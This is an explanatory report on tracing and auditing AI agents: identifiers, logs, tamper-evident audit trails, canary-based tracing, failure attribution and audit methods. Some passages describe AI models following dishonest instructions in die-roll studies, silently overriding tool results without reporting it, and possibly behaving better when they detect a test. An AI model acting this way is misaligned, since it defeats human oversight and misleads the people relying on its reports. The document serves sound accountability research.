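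One response is to require proof that a human is present before a risky action, preferably without revealing the person's name. Another is the *agent channel*, a separate access point for agents. Honest operators would have a reason to use it if it offered simpler pages and higher usage limits. A service could also close it in an emergency without blocking human users. Neither measure would stop someone who proved they were human and then let an agent take over, so IDs are likely to be more useful for tracing accidents than for catching determined criminals.

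Strict requirements would also give power to the deployers whose IDs services accept. If banks and airlines accepted agents only from approved companies, people might have to use agents that kept excessive records or worked badly in their language. Someone running an open-source agent on her own computer might be unable to use the services at all. Both 2024 papers suggest that an organisation modelled on Let's Encrypt could issue IDs to people who run their own agents. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites, and it helped make encrypted connections normal.

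The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a basic website certificate shows that its holder controls a certain web address, not that the holder is honest or easy to find. A free, automatic ID could show that the same agent had returned, but a bank that wanted to know who would be responsible for a loss would still have to check somebody's identity. Free IDs would therefore open up services that need only a stable identifier, but approved deployers might keep their advantage in the services with the most at stake.

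Limiting the requirement to certain services would reduce the loss of privacy and the power of deployers. The two papers suggest starting with large financial transactions, services that contact people, and scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. *Visibility into AI Agents* also proposes focusing on businesses above a certain size. It mentions a gentler alternative in which services accept agents without IDs, but the law takes a missing ID into account when deciding the operator's liability.

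These limits would leave out many of the slow, cumulative harms that prompted the call for visibility. A threshold for large payments would miss nearly all of them. A rule for large businesses would catch more, but it would still miss the harm done if a thousand small companies used the same biased hiring agent.

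## Proposals for activity logs and real-time monitoring

A bank can use an identifier to learn which agent sent a request, but not what the agent did beforehand or what happened as a result. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposed two further measures. *Real-time monitoring* automatically checks an agent's actions as they happen. An *activity log* records the agent's inputs and outputs so that people can reconstruct events later.

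### What monitoring can catch

A monitor must allow or block an action immediately, so it works best where the decision needs little judgement. It can restrict which tools an agent uses, block messages containing sensitive information, and cap spending. It can also detect anomalies. A monitor might have flagged the online shop's agent for buying two months' stock in one weekend, though the same check could delay a genuine order before Christmas.

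A deployer can monitor an agent and block its actions without logging them, just as a messaging service can automatically delete an abusive message without keeping a copy of the conversation. This matters to businesses that do not want a deployer to hold their trade secrets. By 2024, some cloud companies already offered language models with abuse monitoring but no logging, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

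Some problems are visible only when several agents are monitored together. For example, the agents of competing sellers may be colluding if they keep changing their prices together, though a price increase by one agent would be unremarkable. A monitor could use identifiers to work out which agents were involved. It could also flag agents whose failure would do unusually great damage, such as those making very large payments or running many sub-agents. The deployer could pause such an agent until its operator confirmed the action, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

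Monitoring would do little about the biased hiring agent, since no single rejection broke a rule or looked unusual. Somebody would have to analyze thousands of decisions together, perhaps years later, and would need logs to do it.

### What a log should hold

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies what investigators need after an agent causes harm. It recommends that developers and deployers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every component of the harness. A record of the model alone might not show, for instance, that the harness left an error message out of the results it passed to the model.

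Suppose investigators want to know why the traveller's agent booked a flight to Lisbon for 3 May instead of 5 March. These records would help:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Instructions and requests | Whether the traveller wrote "05/03" or "5 March" |
| Tool calls and their results | Which date the agent sent to the airline, and what came back |
| Changes to memory | Whether an old note about date formats misled the agent, and when it was added |
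| Sub-agents | What instructions each one received and what summary it returned |
| The model's written reasoning | Where the date first changed |
| Approvals | Whether the traveller confirmed the purchase, and what her screen displayed |
| Times, versions and identifiers | Which entries belong together, and which model was running |

The written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the model's answer, so it should be interpreted with care. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, adds that investigators need to know which identity the agent used for each tool call. If the agent had used the traveller's own login, the airline's records might not show which actions were hers and which were the agent's.

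Activity logs can omit relevant facts. If an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which would not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a website's terms in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want deployers to also record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

Deployers can record everything, or only summaries, samples or significant actions. Fuller logs are more useful but cost more to store, take more expertise to analyse and expose more private information.

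### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

No single company has all the relevant records. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that uses GPT-4. Duolingo receives its users' data, and OpenAI processes that data because it runs the model, but customers may expect OpenAI to keep it confidential. With agents, a deployer's log is better for explaining the agent's behaviour, and a service provider's for measuring the effects on the service.

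In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts, who warned that the person overseeing an agent may need logs that another organisation controls. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted log extracts and that companies give investigators fuller logs on request.

How long to keep logs is harder to decide, because a harm may appear after the agent has stopped running. An operator may also replace one agent with another that has the same instructions and memory, so investigators may have to combine the logs of both. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. If somebody first suspected the hiring agent of bias after a year, a 30-day log would contain about a twelfth of its decisions.

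Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set a longer period from the start for risky uses. Extensions work well for sudden accidents, but only longer storage from the start is likely to help with slow harms, since nobody knows to ask for an extension until most of the evidence is gone. Some business customers have agreements under which the deployer stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues propose restricting who qualifies.

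Some evidence of a slow harm lies outside any log. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link data on how people use AI with data on incidents and social effects, as the US Food and Drug Administration links the effects of drugs across a population to individual doctors' observations. For the hiring agent, that could mean comparing its decisions with the later employment records of the people it rejected.

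### Audit trails and the hash chain

Kroll's definition of traceability also covers the human decisions behind a system, which a log of the agent's actions leaves out. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording both in a single chronological file. Small programs add technical events, such as a new model version or a change to its instructions. People add three kinds of decision:

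- An *approval* authorises something, such as a release.
- A *waiver* permits an exception to a normal control.
- An *attestation* states that something is true, for example that the company had a licence for its data.

Each decision includes the name of the person responsible, the reasons and what it covers.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The audit trail would show which version was running, which instructions it had and who had approved its release. The bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues have published working software, but they leave the question of how auditors use such records to future research. Their standard fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment. A company that wanted to follow one agent would have to add an identifier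 for the instance.

To make changes detectable, the software gives each entry a *hash*, the same kind of short code as the digest in a signed request. The hash depends on the entry's contents and on the hash of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain. Real systems use SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the idea. In this example, the software multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses 11 instead.

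Suppose the accounting firm's employee had approved only 40 of the 400 proposed deletions, but the harness deleted all 400 files, and someone at the harness company later changed "40" to "400" in the log to hide the fault.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent proposes 400 deletions | 3 × 11 + 400 = 433 | 33 | 33 |
| 2. Employee approves 40 deletions | 3 × 33 + 40 = 139 | 39 | 99 |
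| 3. Harness deletes 400 files | 3 × 39 + 400 = 517 | 17 | 97 |

An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 99, but the log contains 39. If the culprit replaces the 39 with 99, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every later hash, and the log then ends in 97 instead of 17.

Anyone who controls the whole log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, also points out that someone could delete entries from the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. A second organisation therefore needs to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest such outside storage as an option. They also say that recalculating the chain would reveal entries missing from the end, but it would do so only if the auditor had an outside copy for comparison.

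### Records that are incomplete or false

A hash chain protects whatever entry the harness first writes, even a false one such as "employee approves 400 deletions". It also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded, so *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Records are sometimes incomplete without any dishonesty. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by the harnesses of programming agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader, most of them because the harness had left out tool calls. All but two of the 33 came from one harness, SWE-agent, so the result is stronger evidence about that program than about harnesses in general.

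The best remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve an agent's external emails. The agent sends a document to a press address, and its log contains a confirmation from the chat window. The mail server's log shows that the email was sent. But the firm's authorisation server, which issues the required permissions, has no record of one for that recipient and document. If the authorisation log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim that a person approves every external email.

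Proving the claim would take much more, because the firm would have to match every email the server delivered with a valid permission. If it had lost part of the authorisation log, the answer for some emails might be "undecidable". Even perfect records could not show whether the person who clicked "confirm" understood what the agent was about to send.

### Tracing an action and justifying it

A company can know exactly how it came to release an agent and still have had no good reason to release it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* argues that traceability only establishes how things are related, whereas *justifiability* asks whether the evidence available at the time supported a decision. A test of justifiability can therefore return "no". The paper applies it to the release of new versions, which must meet four conditions:

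- The software that the company releases is the software it tested.
- The model version, instructions, tools and other settings that affect behaviour are also the same.
- The test results came from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Somebody with the right authority approved that configuration, at the right point relative to the evidence.

Suppose the harness company tests its agent on Monday and a manager approves it on Tuesday. On Wednesday an engineer rewrites the instructions and releases the agent. The records could include every name and time, but the release would still be unjustified because nobody had tested or approved the new instructions. A similar failure prompted the paper. In all 14 test records for a release, the field identifying the tested system was empty.

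The paper also surveyed the public documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software, models and agents. None recorded a hash of the full configuration by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 assigned version numbers, but a number can stay the same while the system changes. On Vercel, for example, a customer's routing rules can switch the model without a new deployment. Fourteen of the 27 had no record of approvals. Companies may keep better records than their platforms do by default, so the survey cannot show how many releases were unjustified.

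"Justifiability" is an ambitious name for this test, which can stop a release when evidence is missing but cannot show whether the manager read the evidence or whether the release was wise. It also gives injured people no way to complain. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of the agent's actions. Only two clearly described a way to repair a mistake, and only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. One person did the main coding, and the sources may omit controls that exist.

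### Agents that no deployer runs

These proposals mostly rely on a deployer that can monitor the agent and keep its logs. But people can download a model and run an agent on their own computers or on rented machines. They can also combine models from several companies, and then no single company sees enough of the agent's activity to consider it important.

Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could help oversee large operations. A provider that noticed thousands of agents running on its machines could ask the customer for proof of monitoring or logging. This would miss small operations, even though a single agent can do serious harm without using much computing power. It would also miss anyone running agents on their own hardware, whom Stein and colleagues expect to be hard to monitor at scale.

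Service providers are better placed to deal with small operations because an agent must contact them to use their services. A bank could require operators to keep logs as a condition of access, just as it could require identifiers. It could also log the requests it receives. This would provide the kind of independent record that Zhao and colleagues recommend, but it would cover only the agent's dealings with the bank.

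A few compute providers dominate the market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Poor security at one of them could also expose a great deal of private information. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, to learn where the benefits of visibility outweigh the drawbacks, although criminals could ignore them.

### Logging and privacy

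Records of what an agent does often contain information about its user. Logging the trip to Lisbon alone would record the traveller's movements, hotel and meeting. Deployers can collect such details more easily than an employer or government could by watching people directly, because the agent's activity already passes through the deployers' systems.

People need to be able to investigate a medical agent that could make a fatal mistake, but its logs may contain intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability. They suggest basing each person's level of access on their role, and keeping routine data for less time than evidence that a regulator may need.

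The remedies for identifier records apply to logs too, and each suits a different kind of investigation:

- *Aggregation* into totals would be enough to show that the hiring agent favoured one group. Adding small random errors to the totals can further protect individuals, and across a thousand companies those errors would barely affect the result.
- *De-identification* would let investigators compare applicants with similar qualifications without seeing their names, though other details may still identify someone, such as an unusual career.
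- *Access on request* would be necessary for a rejected applicant's complaint, because neither totals nor anonymous records would show why the agent rejected her.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, can delete private data without breaking its hash chain because it calculates the chain from hashes of the private content instead of the content itself. After the retention period, it erases the content but keeps the hashes, along with the fact and outcome of each decision. An auditor can still check the chain, but nobody can recover what the agent read or wrote.

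Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users' representatives decide who may see the logs. This would limit a deployer's power to misuse the logs, but somebody would have to hold the representatives accountable too.

### How record-keeping changes behaviour

Logs can also change how the people they cover behave. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., AIES 2025) builds on the work of Philip Agre, who used *capture* to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. In this process, managers divide an activity into units that a computer can record, require staff to work in those units, and then use the records to adjust the work again. Chappidi and colleagues argue that keeping records for accountability has similar effects, which they call *accountability capture*.

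One of their examples is software that checks office attendance by counting staff badge taps at the door. Employees who know this may tap in, get a coffee and leave. The employer may then change what counts as a visit, as Amazon did when it set a minimum of two hours.

They also surveyed 100 professionals who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Eighty-seven said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some said staff had become more careful. But 47 said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping.

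The survey recruited people online, relied on self-reports, and did not focus on AI agents. It is good evidence that these effects occur but weak evidence of how often. The same effects could easily occur with agents, since a log of an agent's work also records what staff asked it to do and how they supervised it. If the accounting firm used its log to check how long employees spent on each approval, an employee might leave the list of deletions open for ten minutes without reading it.

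One respondent had seen colleagues change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log of every edit would reveal both changes, but a log of only the figures at the time of the audit would preserve the false ones.

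## Experiments on tracing agents and on delegating to them

The case for identifiers and logs rests mostly on argument and on designs that few organisations have used, but researchers have begun to run experiments. Some tested whether an agent can be traced to an account, or a failure to the step that caused it. Others studied how honestly people behave when they delegate work to a machine.

### Finding the account behind an agent

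Suppose a hotel receives 300 messages in one evening from an agent that carries no identifier. The hotel can read the messages but cannot tell who is behind them. The company that serves the agent's language model, here called the vendor, has logs that link each call to a customer's account. But it cannot see what the agent does with the model's replies, so it cannot tell which session the messages came from. The same division of information slowed the response to the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, where the victim and OpenAI investigated separately before connecting their findings.

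Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose to close the gap with a *canary*, a distinctive signal that somebody plants in order to recognise it later. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a canary into something the agent will read. For example, it could have the hotel answer one message with the booking reference K7Q2XD.
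2. It notes the time at which the agent read the reply.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches its logs for that window. If it finds a match, it can warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to investigators.

This approach needs no cooperation from the operator, which is its main advantage over an agent ID. Ordinary operators also don't have to do anything in advance, and the hotel never sees other customers' data.

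The booking reference is an exact-text canary. Six random letters or digits, for example, allow 36⁶ codes, or about 2.2 billion. If a vendor had logged ten million calls in the window, each containing one random code of that form, roughly one search in 200 would produce a false match. In the experiments, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached the model. Some codes never reached it because many agents strip or summarise a web page before the model reads it.

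An operator who wants to avoid being traced can rewrite incoming text, which destroys an exact code. Meaning-based canaries are meant to survive this because they consist of features such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a page. A single angry caller isn't enough to identify anyone, so the investigating body plants a secret combination of features, and the vendor reports a match when enough of them appear in one session. The agent needs these features to do its task, so removing them should make it perform worse.

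With five features planted and no attempt at evasion, the results were:

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Computer-security puzzles | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a small false-match rate (last column) matters because a large vendor has many sessions running at once. If 10,000 conversations fell within the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. Planting nine features and requiring six to match cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search missed a fifth of the marked conversations. A meaning-based search can therefore give investigators a list of accounts to look into, but suspending a customer on that evidence alone would be reckless.

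The results against evasion were mixed. Automatic rephrasing hardly affected detection on web pages but lowered it to 83% in conversations. Against an operator who knew the full list of possible features, detection in conversations fell to 19%. Such an operator also lost information that the agent needed, but the researchers measured that loss at other settings, so its size in this case is unknown. The detection rates may also be inflated, because the conversations were synthetic and the marked web pages and puzzles were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to analyze.

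The method assumes that a vendor hosts the model, keeps its logs and searches them honestly, so it may not trace agents that run on self-hosted models or belong to customers whose logs aren't stored. Investigators also have to place the canary where the agent will read it, so they need to be in contact with the agent or guess where it will go next. The search identifies an account, which someone may have opened with a stolen card.

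### Finding the step that went wrong

Once investigators have the agent's log, they need to find where the failure began. This is hardest in multi-agent systems, where agents with different roles pass work to one another and one agent's mistake can reappear in the output of later agents. In *automated failure attribution*, a program reads the log of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. "Attribution" here does not refer to identifying the operator.

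The standard test for tracing failures is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs for which experts had agreed on the responsible agent and step. The first methods tested identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the right step in at most 14.2%, and some did worse than guessing.

Later methods have done considerably better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reconstruct how an error spreads from step to step and look separately for agents stuck in loops. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check whether each agent correctly used the information it received from the others. The benchmark has two parts, and both papers report them separately:

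| | Right agent, hand-built system (58 runs) | Right step, hand-built system | Right agent, generated systems (126 runs) | Right step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The best programs now find the decisive step about a third of the time in the hand-built system, whose logs are up to 130 steps long, and about half the time in the other systems.

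Much of the improvement may come from the underlying model rather than the method. When Guo and colleagues gave their model the whole log and asked it to choose a step, it was right in 50.0% of the generated runs. The same approach scored 15.9% in the comparison by Liao and colleagues, who mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But newer models are not always better at this, since three more recent open models did worse than GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' method. Neither paper tested its method with the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores don't show the best that either method can do.

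Expert labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so *Who&When Pro* creates failures artificially. Its pipeline replays a successful run up to some point, inserts one error and lets the run continue, so the faulty step is known. This produced 12,326 failed runs. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on the text-based runs, and it found the exact step in 90.9% of them. The same approach found the step in 27.1% of 218 naturally occurring failures.

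Part of that drop arose because the natural logs were longer, averaging 27 steps against six for the artificial ones, and there were far fewer of them to learn from. But the program may also have learned to detect that a step had been inserted rather than that it was mistaken. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after the researchers hid the words that carried the content. On kinds of agent system missing from its training, it was right in 49.0% of all runs, while always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4%. With each system weighted equally, the program did beat that rule comfortably. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of the 811 runs from one system in the same benchmark, a leftover field in the log identified the inserted step, and they had to delete the field before testing.

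Programs do better on a coarser question. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked models to classify why an agent had failed a software task, including whether the task itself was defective. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.929 between human annotators and 0.833 between the humans and the best model, which could run the code and tests. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to defects in the task, an error that would shift responsibility away from the agent's maker.

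### Labels that misdescribe the log

Developers use programs called detectors to attach labels such as "verified" or "correct" to agents' logs, because thousands of logs are too many to read by hand. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested how well such labels matched what the agents had done. They gave eight models school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time, without warning the models. The full experiment covered up to 1,000 runs per model. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could compare the correct answer to each calculation, the answer the calculator returned and the number the agent then used.

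In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and its final answer was correct. The labels recorded a recovery from the fault but no verification, so a reader would have to open the log to learn that the agent had replaced the calculator's result. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. Silent overrides accounted for between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect the detector could determine, depending on the model.

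The detector also made the opposite mistake. It counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was repeating itself without progress. Its labels matched a human reviewer's in 67 of 81 cases (83%), but the reviewer had found no verification in 75 of the 81, so a detector that never reported any would have matched in 93%. Its kappa was only 0.29. Two other people, who labelled runs without seeing the automatic labels, agreed with each other no better than that. "Verified" may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently from a log.

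Careful behaviour on one task also did not reliably predict careful behaviour on another. In a chemistry version of the experiment, five of the models had to look up molecular energies, which they could not work out themselves. When the lookup returned a wrong value, they used it in 681 of the 702 cases that could be decided. Several of these models had often rechecked the calculator on arithmetic, but none reran a faulty calculation in the chemistry task.

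The model gpt-oss-20b scored 52% on the chemistry questions when no errors were planted. In many of the failed runs, the software serving the model had mishandled its requests for tools. The model scored 97% when those runs were excluded. An investigator who saw only the 52% score would have blamed the model's developer for a fault in the serving software.

The researchers used their own detectors, and one researcher chose and reviewed most of the hand-checked runs, so the error rates may not carry over to commercial monitoring products. The same kinds of error probably occur in those products, though, because any rule that looks for a repeated action will miss a correction made without one.

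### Delegation and dishonesty

Traces matter partly because people may behave worse when they act through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* by Nils Köbis and colleagues in 2025, reports 13 studies on this with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

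About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. Between 12% and 16% were honest when they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. The pattern held whether participants chose to delegate or had to.

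The 2023 argument about underspecification concerned how a system might pursue a vague goal. In the die-roll studies, vague instructions appealed to the people giving them, who could profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Such an instruction would look fairly innocent even in an accurate activity log.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. Participants did not consistently ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person. However, most of the human agents refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions, while the language models mostly followed them. Adding a prohibition to the model's instructions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A human assistant who refuses is an informal check on the principal, and an organisation loses that check when it replaces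 the assistant with software that follows such instructions.

The studies provide suggestive but indirect evidence on diffuse responsibility. They measured cheating, and a participant might cheat through a machine because she feels less responsible, or because a dial with "profit" at one end makes cheating look permitted. Each participant was the only person giving orders, so the studies did not test the problem of many hands. The sums were also small, and no identifiable person lost money.

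### From the laboratory to real incidents

The experiments on failure attribution start with a complete log and a known failure, but investigators of a real incident may have neither. The canary experiments used the researchers' own data. No vendor searched its production logs, so it is unknown how many vendors would answer a request to do so, how quickly, or how they would handle the false matches.

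Identifying the decisive step also falls well short of identifying the responsible party. In the accounting firm's case, a good program might find the step where the agent confused father and son, but not the earlier decisions to allow permanent deletion and keep no backup, because those decisions are not steps in the log. The benchmarks reward finding the agent's error, which helps an engineer fix it but could mislead a court that wants to know who should have prevented the loss.

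Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. For example, to show that an old note about date formats led an agent to book the wrong date, 3 May, investigators would have to restart the agent from the same point without the note and see whether it still chose that date.

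That requires a faithful copy of the original situation, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment, in which tools failed at random, at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies of each point had identical hashes and behaved identically, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The final results were the same in every case and no language model was involved, so the experiment does not show how much this would matter for a real agent. But these researchers had set out to save everything, whereas after a real accident there may be no saved state at all, and the vendor may already have replaced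 the model.

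## How algorithm auditing is being adapted to agents

Investigators can use a log to study one accident, but they need an algorithm audit to find out whether an agent treats thousands of people fairly. Researchers developed two main forms of audit for software that ranks, scores and recommends, and both need changes to work on agents.

### Audits from inside and outside a company

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a system is still in development. Most of the authors worked at Google. The audit has five stages:

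1. *Scoping*: auditors establish what the product is for, which ethical principles the company has adopted and whom the product could affect.
2. *Mapping*: they record who works on the system, interview them and start a list of ways it could fail.
3. *Artifact collection*: they gather documents about the data and models, and can require the engineers to write any that are missing.
4. *Testing*: they try to provoke the failures on the list, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
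5. *Reflection*: they compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers.

The paper illustrates the stages with an invented consultancy. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The audit reveals that the detector would often fail for autistic people and people whose cultures have different norms about smiling, and the consultancy might respond by collecting more varied training data. Another client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the audit might end the project.

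Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, and act before anyone is harmed. But they share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. In Bovens's terms, they are a weak forum because they depend on the actor they judge.

Outsiders usually have to audit a system by observing its behavior. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built a program that browses the web as many simulated users. In one experiment, it set some users' gender to female and others' to male on Google's ad settings page, sent all of them to job websites and collected the ads they received. The simulated men more often saw ads from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. Because the two groups differed only in the gender setting, it very probably caused the difference in ads. The researchers could not tell whether Google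 or the advertisers were responsible. This kind of experiment can reveal discrimination but can't prove that there is none.

Even identical accounts sometimes get different results, for instance because a company is testing two versions of a page. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) measured this noise by running the same searches at the same time from two accounts with identical settings. The differences between those two accounts served as a baseline for judging differences between other accounts.

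### What agents change

Suppose researchers send the hiring agent pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The harness may save notes from the first interview, so the agent has a different memory when it interviews the second applicant. The model can also respond differently to the same text, so one rejection proves little. The company behind the model might update it halfway through the test without changing the model's name. If the researchers find a bias, it could come from the model, the harness company's instructions or the employer's notes, and an outsider cannot see which.

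The harm may also lie in a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. The agent might ask women one extra question about their availability, note any hesitation and use the note a week later to rank candidates. A test of the final decisions would detect the result but not how it came about. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore defines agent auditing as reconstructing agents' behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the evidence. This is considerably more than Datta and colleagues attempted, and it requires records. The paper recommends that developers treat auditability as a design requirement and publish a short "Auditability Card" for each system.

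Certifying an agent once, at release, would not be enough either. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent may act differently when it works with other agents than when auditors test it alone. In the worst case, it may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### Changing one component at a time

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, adapts the paired-account method by comparing versions of an agent that differ in one component. The software for this, called TRACE, works as follows:

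1. *Open harness*: TRACE runs the model in Pi, an open-source harness that OpenClaw also uses. Researchers can read every instruction the model receives. TRACE fixes the harness version and keeps out stray files from the researcher's own computer.
2. *One change at a time*: the researcher describes a baseline agent and then a set of conditions, each of which might change only the memory, for example.
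3. *Fixed search results*: the search tool can return the same prepared articles every time, so a difference in the sources an agent cites cannot come from the search engine.
4. *Repeated runs*: TRACE runs each condition many times and can shuffle the order, which makes it less likely that a model update affects one condition more than another.
5. *Full records*: TRACE saves everything the harness sends to the model, along with tool calls, changes to files and the model name that the provider reports.

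Hagar used TRACE to test whether a note in an agent's memory changes which news sources the agent cites. Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. For each question, the search tool returned ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist, and right-leaning publishers, and one that contained misinformation or a conspiracy claim. The agent had either no memory or one of nine short notes about the user. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

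| Note about the user | What Hagar measured | Average change from no note |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a particular left-leaning publisher | Whether it was among the first three sources cited | +33 percentage points |
| Likes a particular centrist publisher | The same | +33 points |
| Likes a particular right-leaning publisher | The same | +39 points |
| Is a Republican | Political balance of the first three sources | 0.125 to the right |
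| Is a Democrat | The same | 0.035 to the left, not statistically significant |
| Distrusts mainstream media | The same | 0.123 to the right |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Whether the answer cited the misinformation or conspiracy article | +6.3 points |
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | All of these | No detectable change |

The balance score runs from −1, when every source leans left, to 1, when every source leans right. Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer would shift the score by roughly 0.125.

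The result for preferred publishers appeared in all six models and held when any one question was removed. Anthropic's models cited about seven of the ten articles anyway, so the note mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. OpenAI's models cited about three, and the note often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out.

The misinformation result is weaker. OpenAI's models never cited those articles. Among Anthropic's models, the citation rate rose from 24% to 54% for Opus 5.5 and from 6% to 20% for Fable 5.1, but fell from 26% to 20% for Sonnet 5.5. When Hagar analysed the data with a different statistical model, the evidence for an overall increase was inconclusive. The count also includes answers that cited an article in order to criticise it. The note also mentioned that the user was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, so the effect of distrust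 cannot be separated from the effect of that interest. The finding justifies examining Opus 5.5 more closely, but it is weak evidence about agents in general.

Unlike the advertising study, TRACE can attribute an effect to one component. But its experiment is less realistic, because people don't use the agent it tests. Commercial products have their own harnesses and build up memories over many conversations.

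### How many runs an audit needs

Because an agent's answers vary, auditors have to decide how many runs to pay for. A standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of independent runs needed in each condition:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

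Suppose an agent cites a false article in 10% of answers without a certain note in its memory and in 16.3% with it. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.136) / 0.063², or about 450 runs per condition. If a note raised the rate at which an agent cited a publisher from 30% to 66%, about 27 runs per condition would be enough.

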